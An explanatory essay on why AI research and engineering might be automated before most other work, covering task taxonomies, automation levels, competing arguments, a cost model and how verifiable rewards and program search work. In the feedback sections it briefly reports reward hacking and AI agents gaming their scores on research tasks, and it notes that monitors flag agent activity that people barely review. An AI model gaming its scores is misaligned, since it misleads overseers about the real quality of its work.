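# Why AI research and engineering might be automated before most other work

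## What AI research and engineering consist of, and what it means to automate them early

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that make AI systems more capable. It includes choosing ideas, writing code, training models and evaluating the results. Frontier labs are the few companies that train the most capable general models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs already use AI models to do much of their own research and engineering, and they aim to have them do more.

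Many people expect AI to take over AI research and engineering before most other jobs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says that AI R&D "may well be automated before most other work". Its authors include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the view has support outside the companies that would profit from it.

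The expectation is that AI R&D will be automated before most other work, whenever that happens. This could be right even if AI needs decades to do the whole job. It could be wrong if most desk jobs disappear within five years but AI R&D is the last of them to go.

### How a company makes a frontier model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and predicts what comes next. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a computer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, compares each prediction with what actually followed, and slightly adjusts the numbers to make later predictions more accurate. This uses thousands of chips at once. A training run can now last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

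After pre-training, a model continues text well but follows instructions badly. The company then trains it further, partly on examples and ratings from people and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the training process rewards the better attempts and adjusts the model's parameters to make similar attempts more likely. For some tasks, a program can check whether an attempt succeeded without a person grading it, for instance by running the tests that come with a piece of code. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied heavily on this kind of feedback.

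Staff also evaluate the model by testing it on exam questions and programming tasks and by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. If they are satisfied, the company makes it available to users. Running a trained model to get output is called inference, and every answer uses computing power that somebody pays for. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps. It reads the task, runs a command, sees the result and continues, sometimes for hours. People who talk about AI doing AI research mostly mean agents, and the cost of inference is roughly the counterpart of a human worker's wages.

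Labs can't do a three-month run for every idea, so researchers try an idea on a smaller model, compare the result with the same model without the change, and estimate whether the gain will hold at full size. These experiments run on a limited stock of chips (experiment compute). It is unclear how much small experiments reveal about large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but other findings may not carry over to the largest ones.

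### What the staff do all day

The US government's occupational database, O\*NET, describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks. Economists often use it to study automation, but it is too coarse for studying the automation of AI research and engineering. The first task in its closest entry to a frontier lab researcher is analyzing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software, which could describe the work of almost anyone at the lab. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published by the research group Epoch AI in June 2026, offers a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six phases, based on earlier studies and the authors' own brainstorming.

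The table gives one task from each phase. The short descriptions follow OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which sorted the output of the company's own agents by Epoch's list. The tasks for Design and Analyze come from *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University. The other four tasks come from Epoch.

| Phase | What it covers | One task |
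|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go | Choose the next experiment |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Plan an experiment that tests a hypothesis |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the code for the experiment |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving users | Watch a training run and rescue it when something goes wrong |
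| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Interpret an unexpected result |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Write a memo with the main takeaways |

Suppose a researcher suspects that more worked solutions in the training text would make a model better at geometry. Her team has to agree to give the idea some chips (Decide). She plans a comparison between two small models, one trained with the extra text and one without (Design), then collects the text and writes the code (Build). She starts both runs and checks on them, because a faulty chip or a bad setting can ruin days of computing (Run). The geometry score rises but the model gets worse at algebra, and she has to work out why (Analyze). She writes up the results (Communicate), and somebody senior decides whether the new text goes into the next big model. As OpenAI points out in its description of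 the process, a failure at any step can hold up all the others.

Many staff maintain large clusters of chips or keep the service running for users, rather than testing ideas of their own. Epoch counts both kinds of work under Run. Most accounts exclude raising money, hiring and renting buildings from the core work. Toner and colleagues count the design and manufacture of better hardware as AI R&D where it improves AI, while Epoch includes only the research workflow of an AI company. Whether hardware is included matters for any claim about automation, because chip factories involve a great deal of physical work and take years to build.

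### Engineering and research

Most frontier labs employ both research engineers and research scientists. The engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments, make programs run faster and assemble datasets. The scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, rank ideas and allocate computing power. Scientists depend more on "research taste", the field's term for judgement about which problems, ideas and results are worth pursuing.

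The line between scientists' and engineers' work is blurry in practice. Toner and colleagues give the interpretation of unexpected results to scientists, but just afterwards, when they sort a different list of tasks, they give the analysis of results to engineers. Still, the distinction matches a real difference in what AI can do. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, the model's core contributors rated how independently AI worked on each part of the project. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4 of 5, where AI works alone towards goals that people set. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm was at level 2, where people specify the procedure, and never rose above level 3. The gap is wide, though the ratings are one team's opinion of its own project.

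Older forecasts also expected agents to take over engineering while people still chose what to try. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, two of the most optimistic researchers expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a description in plain language. Based on how the two said they spent their time, that could have covered half or more of their work.

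### What "automated" can mean

Epoch rates each task on a scale from 0 to 5 according to how much current AI automates it:

- 0: AI adds nothing.
- 1: AI is marginal, handy now and then for looking something up or polishing a text.
- 2: AI assists. It speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- 3: AI collaborates. It does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the calls and joins the pieces.
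- 4: AI leads. It does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves.
- 5: AI is autonomous, with little or no human involvement.

Epoch calls these ratings quite subjective, and two careful people could easily differ by a point. The scale is still useful because writers use "automated" to refer to very different parts of it.

In the weakest sense, automation means that AI assists people. Toner and colleagues define automated AI R&D as any use of AI that speeds up progress in the field, which includes tools that complete lines of code. In a stronger sense, people delegate whole pieces of work and check the results, which corresponds roughly to levels 3 and 4. An example is OpenAI's "research intern", a goal the company said it had reached in September 2026. This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that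 would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such agents still need steering, and people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Full automation, the strongest sense, means that AI does the whole job better or more cheaply than people, with no human needed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". A score of 5 on every line of Epoch's list would be a fair but imperfect sign of full automation, because agents may have no use for memos, new tasks may appear, and future systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble today's work.

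Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out to measure how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, using Epoch's levels. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes the results for August 2026. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, AI led 26% of the work, and no part that Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously. The claim that AI has automated AI research at Anthropic is therefore close to true if "automated" means delegated under close direction, but false if it means that people are no longer needed.

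### What AI can do and what people hand to it

A lab may have a model that could choose the next experiment but still leave the choice to a person, because it does not trust the model or wants somebody to be answerable for the result. Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore track what labs hand over to AI agents. They distinguish between doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions, and consider the handover complete only when agents have both the ability and the authority to do all three. By their account, labs have handed over decision-making least. People still set the broad direction of research and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model.

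Work can also be handed to AI before AI has been shown to do it well. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them, largely because no staff could read them all. This does not show that AI reviews the records as well as a person would, and Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the steps in which AI summarises the flags and people review them.

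Ability and handover also need separate evidence. Tests on set tasks measure ability, while measuring handover requires company records of who did what. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), existing tests mainly cover software engineering and provide much less evidence about coming up with research ideas and ranking them. A high score may therefore not show that an AI system can do a large part of the job.

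### Before which other work?

"Before most other work" is just as ambiguous. It may mean before physical work, such as nursing or building. That is the weakest claim, and many desk jobs would meet it too. It may mean before other computer work, such as accounting, law or design, which is a stronger claim because those jobs are also digital. Or it may mean before other research, which is the strongest claim because mathematicians, for example, also work with symbols, and computers can check many of their results too. Under any of these readings, "most" allows a few other occupations to be automated first without making the claim false.

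Whether AI research is being automated early depends on what it is compared with. It looks early next to nursing or building, because agents do days' worth of a researcher's work at a time, while nurses and builders still do most of theirs by hand. But it may well be late compared with mathematics, because AI settled one of the hardest questions in that field before it could run a lab's research programme. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The same account, OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, says that people at the company still set research priorities and judge the results.

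There is a strong case that mathematics is ahead of AI research in automating delegated work, which includes proving a theorem that somebody else has stated, however hard that is. But mathematicians do more than solve problems that others set. AI research also involves more than delegated work, and setting a lab's priorities is one of the last steps towards automating it fully.

### The reasons people give

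People who expect AI R&D to go early rely on six reasons, and Chan, Winter and colleagues name the first four.

1. The work is almost entirely digital, so an agent can do it without a body.
2. A computer can check much of it without human judgement, for instance by timing a program or counting a model's errors on unseen data.
3. AI companies know this work from the inside and hold data on how their own staff do it.
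4. They want to automate it first, because doing so would give them an edge over their competitors.
5. Few licences, laws or professional rules keep an agent from doing a lab's research.
6. The people who do the work now are very expensive, so replacing even part of their time could save a lot of money.

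## The arguments for and against expecting AI research to go early

Most of the case for AI R&D going early comes from essays and forum posts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential version in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that to transform the world soon, AI would have to master "just AI research", which people can do entirely at a computer. He is replying to sceptics, who often doubt that this will happen because they think AI would have to master everything, including robotics and laboratory biology. He calls an AI researcher's job fairly straightforward: read the literature, think of a question, write an experiment to test it, interpret the result and start again.

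He adds that some of the biggest advances in the field were very simple. One was to rescale the numbers passing through a network so they stay in a sensible range. Another was to add a layer's input back to its output, so that the layer computes f(x) + x instead of f(x). An agent could write either change in a few lines of code, but finding them is harder, because a researcher could make thousands of equally small changes to a network and most would do nothing useful.

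*Automating AI Research* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, makes an argument that relies less on breakthroughs. Clark thinks that ideas like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come along only occasionally. Most of the time, people take a system that works, make it bigger, fix what breaks and repeat. Agents could do much of this without being inventive, though progress would be slower than with new ideas. Clark concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but he is unsure about research. In May 2026, he saw only preliminary signs that AI could produce new ideas. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem a few months later, which weakens that doubt, at least for mathematics. Clark had already warned that mathematics and computer science might suit AI unusually well.

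### Why labs might start with themselves

*AI development as the first fully-automated job*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AI development will be the first job to be fully automated. Its author used to think it would obviously be the last, since an AI that could do it could then automate all the others. The post argues that current methods need a lot of data about each job. Even for work that AI could learn to do, collecting that data could take years, especially if workers fear for their jobs and stall. AI developers know their own field best and, in the author's view, accept the risk of automating themselves. The post gives no evidence about how either group behaves, but collecting the data would delay automation even if every worker cooperated.

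Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, gives a different reason for the same order in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025). He argues that the AI industry is small and can't have many priorities, and that this is why coding agents were basically the only competent agents by that point in 2025. A lab that wants to win the race tries to speed up its own research, and has little reason to automate anything else, except to raise or earn money. Paleka therefore expects AI to take over AI research fairly steadily, and other desk work to follow more abruptly. In between, he expects a year or two in which public models are much worse at unrelated work than they could be, because the best people are working on other things.

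If he is right, AI research will be automated first, but other work may follow soon after. The exception for earning money could also be large, since labs have to pay for their chips and most potential customers don't do AI research.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D automation?*, posted by OscarD on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 March 2025, gives the fullest list of reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. OscarD, who now works on research and grantmaking in AI safety, compares AI research with other jobs that people can do remotely. The reasons include high pay, light regulation, AI companies' knowledge of the work, and their private data, such as the history of changes to their code. OscarD acknowledges that the companies' confidence in early automation may be misguided or hype, but notes that it could be self-fulfilling because they choose what to automate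 first.

OscarD also argues that ability raises productivity unusually strongly in research. A researcher two standard deviations above average might be vastly more productive than a typical colleague, while the cleverest architects probably outdo ordinary ones by far less. A model that reasons slightly better than people but is clumsy at other things would then be most useful in research.

The enormous pay of some AI researchers is only weak support for this. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) argues that large gaps in pay would appear even if the stars were only slightly better than an average postdoc, because a small edge is valuable when it applies to something huge. Saving 1% of a billion-dollar training budget, for example, is worth $10 million. On this account, high pay partly reflects the size of the budgets that researchers influence, and an AI slightly worse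 than the best people could be a poor replacement for them.

### A cost condition that ties the reasons together

Most of these reasons affect whether AI can finish a task more cheaply than a person. Suppose an agent's attempt at a task costs c to run and k to check, and succeeds with probability p. Putting AI to use costs a further f per task, for things like legal review and connecting the agent to a company's systems. A person would cost w for the same finished task. If the agent keeps trying until an attempt passes the check, it needs 1/p attempts on average, so AI is cheaper when

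(c + k)/p + f < w

Suppose, with invented numbers, that c = $5, p = 0.1 and f = 0, so the agent needs ten attempts on average. If each check costs $1, a finished task costs $60. If each check costs $200, perhaps because an expert has to read every attempt, a finished task costs $2,050. If a person would do the task for $500, the agent is much cheaper than the person with the $1 check and much more expensive with the $200 check. Even if the agent were free to run, a finished task would still cost $2,000 with the $200 check. To match the person's $500, the agent would have to succeed on 41% of attempts with the $200 check, but only 1.2% with the $1 check.

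Each of the six reasons for expecting AI R&D to go early acts on one or two of these terms.

| Reason | Term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The work is digital | c | An attempt needs no robot or laboratory |
| A computer can check much of it | k and p | Checks cost little, and labs can use them to train better agents |
| Labs know the work and hold data on it | p | Agents can learn from examples of the real job |
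| Labs want to automate it first | p | The work gets more training effort than other jobs |
| Few rules stand in the way | f | Labs can use an agent as soon as it is good enough |
| The staff are expensive | w | An agent can be costly and still save money |

The condition assumes that attempts are independent. If an agent with a 10% success rate has a one-in-ten chance at every task, twenty attempts at each task would solve about 88% of them. If it instead always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, twenty attempts still solve only 10%. Real agents probably fall in between, since an agent that misunderstands a problem will often misunderstand it again.

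Checks also have to be accurate. Suppose one in ten attempts is good (p = 0.1), and a check passes every good attempt but also 5% of the bad ones. About 31% of the accepted results would then be wrong. This share rises as tasks get harder and good attempts become rarer, so a check that is easy to run but slightly unreliable helps least on the tasks where the agent most needs it.

Finally, the condition applies to one task at a time, so it doesn't by itself determine which jobs will be automated first. OscarD expects the first AI systems that can replace remote workers to be expensive to run and in short supply, so companies would use them where workers cost the most. If running AI on a task costs $300, it saves money when it replaces $2,000 of research work but not when it replaces $200 of clerical work. This reason for automating research earlier weakens as running costs fall, and OscarD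 notes that they tend to fall quickly. The argument also applies to other highly paid desk jobs, such as quantitative trading.

### When the check is an experiment

For a research idea, k includes the experiment that tests whether the idea works. Although a computer may be able to score the result without human judgement, the experiment may still use many chips for a week. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that the time experiments take would limit progress even if AI labour were abundant.

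However, a human researcher's ideas need the same experiments, so a fair comparison includes the cost of experiments for both. Suppose a researcher spends $1,000 of working time on each idea and one idea in five works, while an agent spends $5 on each idea and one in ten works. If an experiment costs $100, each working idea costs $5,500 from the researcher and $1,050 from the agent. If an experiment costs $10,000, each working idea costs $55,000 from the researcher and $100,050 from the agent, so the researcher is cheaper even though their time costs 200 times as much per idea. As experiments get more expensive, the low cost of AI labour matters less and research taste matters more.

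Aschenbrenner gives an example of how taste saves computing power. An intern at a frontier lab told him that they had suggested many experiments, and a senior researcher had said there was no need to run them because the results were predictable. He thinks AI could develop even better intuitions by reading the whole literature and training to predict the outcomes of millions of experiments. People at AI labs agreed with him that most projects could use 3 to 10 times less computing power if they avoided silly bugs and ran only the most informative experiments. Forethought's interviewees likewise thought that AI could remove subtle bugs and stop unpromising experiments early.

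These are informed guesses, and no one has yet measured savings of that size across a lab's research. Paleka is also more doubtful about training models to have research taste. A model needs to see how ideas turn out to learn which ones are good, but the results are sparse and often arrive long after the idea. The other parts of a researcher's work, such as turning instructions into code or spotting a bug, give labs far more examples to train on.

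### Why research can tolerate failed attempts

An agent that fails nine times in ten may be useful in research but not in surgery. OscarD argues that in research, the quality of the best idea matters much more than the number of bad ones. If a hundred agents each try a different way to make training cheaper and ninety-nine get nowhere, the lab can keep the one that works and discard the rest. A hospital can't do ten operations and keep only the best, because each operation is on a different patient.

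The cost condition leaves this difference out because it counts only the money wasted on a failed attempt. If each failure also does damage worth d, AI's expected cost per finished task rises by d(1 − p)/p, which is nine times d when p = 0.1. In the earlier example, damage of only $100 per failure would raise the cost from $60 to $960. When a small experiment fails, d is close to zero because the result harms nobody and the lab has already paid for the chips. In surgery, a failure may kill the patient, so even a 99% success rate could be unacceptable.

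For this to work, a lab also has to identify the good idea without using much computing power. As OscarD acknowledges, computing power for experiments is scarce, so having many bad ideas would still be a problem if ruling them out took a lot of it.

A lab can't tolerate bad ideas when it combines many ideas in one large training run. Suppose a team includes ten changes, each with a 95% chance of being harmless, and any harmful change would spoil the model. The run then has only about a 60% chance of succeeding. The lab may have no time or chips for a second try, so the worst change matters more than the best one. Labs reduce this risk by testing changes at a smaller scale first, and Aschenbrenner says a lot of computing power goes into validating changes at larger scales before the final run.

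Some researchers skip much of that testing. In a "yolo run", they make many ambitious changes at once and rely on intuition to get them right. Aschenbrenner cites the researcher Jason Wei's view that people who can do this are 10 to 100 times better AI researchers than others. If that is even roughly true, some of the most valuable work in AI research depends more on getting a single attempt right than on searching through many small ones. AI could still do most of the small experiments early, but it would need a much higher success rate to replace the people who decide what goes into the big run.

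### The case for other jobs going first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for the opposite order in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), the essay OscarD was answering. They think people underestimate how hard research is to automate because people picture it as forming hypotheses, analysing data and writing code, the kind of reasoning AI models seemed best at when the essay appeared. But a researcher also has to keep a complicated project on course for months, coordinate with colleagues, work with many kinds of software and often handle equipment.

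An AI that could do all this well could also do many simpler jobs, so Erdil and Barnett expect AI to replace a large share of the general workforce before it can fully replace researchers. In its strictest form, the argument is that if research requires every ability that IT support requires, plus others, then AI can't become able to do research before it can do IT support.

They also argue that anybody who wants to create the most value should automate ordinary work, because the US economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D. By their estimate, private and public R&D account for only about 0.4 of the roughly 1.9 percentage points of annual growth in US labour productivity since 1988. Much of the rest came from investment in buildings and equipment, and some from better management and learning on the job. A company that pays for R&D also captures only part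 of the benefit, because other companies can use what it discovers. This gives it less reason to use its AI systems for research.

### How much of this applies to AI research

The financial argument is better evidence of where AI will create value than of which job it will take over first. In the comments on the essay's LessWrong copy, one of its authors restated the thesis as a claim that automating R&D alone would raise output by much less than automating labour broadly. That could be true even if AI research were automated first. The cost condition depends on w, the price of one task, and not on the total wage bill.

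Still, a large wage bill attracts investment in automation, and on this measure AI research looks even less attractive than R&D as a whole, because its wage bill is only a small part of the R&D total. But the wage bill for ordinary labour is spread across thousands of different jobs, many of which need their own data and their own deployment work. A lab that automates its own research has to deploy the system in only one workplace, and can use the improvements in every later model. A commenter in the same discussion argued that a researcher who spends a year automating one narrow task could have spent it building artificial researchers, which could then automate many tasks.

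The value of that investment depends on how much research would speed up with more AI labour. Erdil and Barnett doubt that it would speed up dramatically, because researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and chips limit how many experiments they can run. If they are right, labs may be overestimating the gains. Labs could still automate their own research first, because they base their decisions on the gains they expect.

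The argument about abilities needs closer examination because Erdil and Barnett's worked example is medical science, not AI research. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O\*NET and judged that only six, including just one of the five most important, needed abstract reasoning alone. The six include writing articles and applying for grants, while the other eight include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes. Erdil and Barnett also had a language model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations, and by its labels, too, much of the work needs physical presence or complex use of a computer. All these labels are rough judgements, though biologists clearly do need laboratories.

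AI researchers do little physical work. Epoch AI itself has since observed that one could say almost everything in an AI engineer's job involves software. People do have to install chips and repair data centres, but a researcher can choose an experiment, run it and interpret the result without touching this equipment. The physical part of the objection therefore applies to R&D in general but hardly at all to AI R&D, unless AI R&D includes making the hardware.

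Without the physical work, the skills needed for more common jobs are also less clearly a subset of those needed for AI research. Erdil and Barnett's examples of more common jobs are retail workers, real estate agents and IT professionals. Retail workers have to fill shelves and real estate agents have to show people round houses, but AI researchers do neither. AI could therefore become able to do AI research before it can do those jobs, even if research is much harder for humans to learn. IT support fits Erdil and Barnett's argument better, since it is also mostly done at a computer and seems to need less planning and judgement than AI research.

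The objection about agency does carry over to AI research. One of the eight medical tasks that need more than reasoning is planning and directing studies, and AI labs have plenty of similar work. Somebody has to notice that a project has drifted from its purpose, decide whether to drop it and persuade other teams to share their chips. Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they named reliability as an obstacle to automation, along with reasoning and novelty. OpenAI's agents have since completed some research tasks lasting several days, but they still need steering.

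Clark's partial answer is that much of what AI researchers do breaks down into jobs of a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, and that agents can now handle jobs of that length. How far this helps depends on whether the lab can check the pieces separately. Suppose a project has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If nobody can tell whether a step went wrong until the end, the project succeeds only about 36% of the time. If a reliable check follows every step, the agent can repeat the ones it fails and needs about 21 attempts, on average, to complete all 20 steps.

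Checks of this kind are easy to imagine for code, which either runs or doesn't, but much harder to design for the decision to spend the next three months on one idea rather than another. So the agency objection is a weak argument against expecting AI to do most of a lab's engineering soon, but a strong one against expecting it to soon replace the people who direct the research. An AI that could replace them too could probably run an IT help desk. If help desks still employ people by then, it will more likely be because of training effort or the cost of adoption than because AI lacks the ability.

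## How machine learning experiments provide automatic feedback

People call AI research unusually easy to check mainly because its experiments produce numbers. A researcher or an AI agent can compare the numbers from two training runs without asking for anyone's opinion.

### What an experiment measures

| Score | How a computer works it out |
|---|---|
| Error on unseen data | Give the model text from outside its training data, take the probability it gave to each word that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms |
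| Benchmark accuracy | Compare the model's answers to a fixed set of questions with an answer key and count the share that match |
| Training speed | Count the words processed per second, or time how long the model takes to reach a set error |
| Memory use | Record the most memory the program occupied at any moment |
| Passed tests | Run the code on prepared inputs and count the correct outputs |

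If a language model gives the right next word a probability of 50%, its error on that word is 0.69. If it gives 10%, the error is 2.30. Averaging this error over millions of words can reveal very small improvements. If the average falls from 3.00 to 2.97, the model typically gives the right word a probability about 3% higher than before, such as 5.13% instead of 4.98%.

Researchers usually need more than one score, since a change that halves memory use is worthless if it ruins accuracy. They often hold one score constant and measure another, for example by timing how long each version takes to reach the same error.

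### Training a model on attempts that pass a check

Labs can use an automatic score to train the model that makes the attempts. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open language model, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Labs had previously relied on a second model that predicted which answers people would like. This method replaces that model with a program that checks the answer.

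Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list. The model makes eight attempts, and two of them pass the tests. Each success gets a reward of 1 and each failure gets 0, so the group's mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.43. The training program then computes for each attempt

advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

The advantage is about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the two successful attempts more likely and the six failures less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Rarer successes get larger advantages. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, and if seven had passed, each would have got only +0.38. Methods that compare attempts within a group were the dominant approach in May 2026, according to *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026).

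In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese lab DeepSeek used automatic feedback to train a model on questions in mathematics, coding and logic. The model made about 5.3 million attempts (16 at each question, with 32 questions per step and 10,400 steps). DeepSeek graded them all with simple rules, such as matching the final answer or running test cases. The model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

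DeepSeek used learned reward models for tasks that no rule could grade, such as general writing, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of a later training stage. Training longer on those scores could lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores without giving better answers. With a reliable check, a lab can therefore train for much longer before higher scores stop reflecting better answers.

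Sometimes people can rewrite a task to make it checkable. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions, describes a set of 17,000 mathematics problems that all have whole-number answers. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model changed the question to ask for a + b + c, which a program can compare with the answer key more reliably.

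The method works poorly on tasks the model rarely solves. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model with a 1% success rate will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts needed to see at least one success and one failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the success rate. This is 3 attempts when p is 50%, but about 100 when p is 1%.

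The system in *DAPO* discards tasks on which all attempts succeed or all fail. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty and may limit progress on the hardest ones. It proposes giving harder problems more attempts, though each extra attempt must also be checked.

### Searching for a better program

The other use of a score leaves the model as it is and improves a piece of code. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-known example. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. The system then repeats four steps:

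1. Propose: a language model reads some earlier programs with their scores and suggests a change.
2. Run: the system applies the change and runs the new program.
3. Score: the scoring function turns the result into one or more numbers.
4. Keep: the program goes into a database with its scores, and later proposals build mostly on the best ones while preserving some variety.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google used the system of that name to speed up the training of its Gemini models. Training involves multiplying huge grids of numbers, and a chip has to split each multiplication into smaller blocks. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the block sizes, scoring each candidate by its measured running time on Google's chips. Half of the grid shapes guided the search, and the other half tested whether the rule worked more generally. The new rule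 made this operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so the operation had probably taken up about a twentieth of that time. The search took days instead of the months engineers had needed.

The system also sped up a core step in running a trained model by 32%, and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres. These gains are modest, but saving even 1% of a frontier training run is worth a lot of money. Google DeepMind's update a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that Google now uses the system regularly in chip design and that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

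People still have to decide what to measure before a search can run automatically, and this can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that guided the system to valid solutions.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tried both search and reinforcement learning on AI research. A language model proposed ideas for training other models, and an automatic system wrote the code and ran the experiments. In reinforcement learning, the reward was accuracy on held-out questions in one setting and 1 divided by the error in the other, with 0 for any idea whose code failed (*Continually self-improving AI*, 2026). Reinforcement learning improved the average idea but not the best one, because the model converged on simple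 ideas.

The reward plausibly caused this, because a simple idea is less likely to crash and score 0, so proposing simple ideas tends to raise the average score. But in research the best idea matters more than the average one. The experiment used a fairly small open model, and a stronger one might do better, but training would still favor a high average over the best idea unless the reward changed.

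### Why easy checks might decide what AI learns

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei turned this into a general prediction. Many tasks, such as sudoku, are easier to check than to do. Wei argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. He lists five conditions: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the score can rank answers instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

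Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei notes, benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular, so there are few failures on them to compare with the successes. DeepSeek's training details are better support because they show one lab using rule-based and learned scores side by side.

AI research meets Wei's conditions to very different degrees, depending on the task.

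| Condition | Making a program faster | Changing how a model trains | Choosing a research direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Yes: the same output in less time | Mostly, though one score may rise while another falls | Often disputed |
| Fast check | Seconds or minutes | Minutes for a tiny model, months for the largest | Months or years |
| Many checks at once | Yes | As many as the chips allow | Few, because each direction occupies a team |
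| Low noise | Timings vary little and are easy to repeat | Results vary from run to run | Success has many causes and few comparable cases |
| Graded score | Time saved | Size of the error | Only a rough ranking |

AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini belongs in the first column, much of what people mean by AI research in the second, and the choices of senior researchers in the third. Wei observes that some scientific hypotheses are much harder to check than to propose, giving the example of a new diet, which takes one sentence to describe and years to test. A proposal to change the data for a lab's next big model has the same problem, though testing it takes less time.

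Even an agreed standard partly reflects the choices of whoever set it. The programmer Alperen Keles points out that two people would rarely write the same tests for a system. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect AI to take over any work that people can reduce to a metric, but warn that its output can satisfy the metric without being what people wanted. AI agents also sometimes game their scores on research tasks.

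In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that capabilities research has clear metrics, whereas safety research mostly lacks them, because traits such as honesty are hard to define and score. If he is right, automatic feedback favours capabilities research over safety research.

### How many runs it takes to see a small gain

Two runs of the same training program rarely end with the same score, because the model's starting parameters and the order of its data are usually random. To find out whether a change helps, a researcher has to tell its effect apart from this variation. The usual formula for the number of runs of each version is

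n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/g)²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and g is the true gain. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% (95% confidence), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size (80% power). If the gain is half as large as the variation between runs, n is about 63, so the comparison takes 126 runs. A gain as large as the variation needs only 16 runs of each version, but a gain a tenth as large needs about 1,570.

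With one run of each version, a change that improves the score by half the standard deviation between runs would beat the original only 64% of the time. That is better than chance, so a search could still make progress if it accepted some mistakes. But searches also select for lucky results. If an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, the luckiest will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which is five times the real gain above. An agent that keeps the winner without running it again will accumulate useless changes in its program.

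Some scores are noisier than others. AIME has only 30 problems, so chance in a model's answers gives the score from a single attempt a standard deviation of up to about 9 percentage points. *DAPO* therefore ran the exam 32 times and averaged the results, which reduces the standard deviation to at most 1.6 points. Even then, one of the team's changes raised the score only from 41 to 42, which could have been luck. The team valued the change partly because it made training more stable, so they were relying on judgement as well as the score. Repeating the exam also doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, and averaging that out requires more runs.

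### Five minutes or three months

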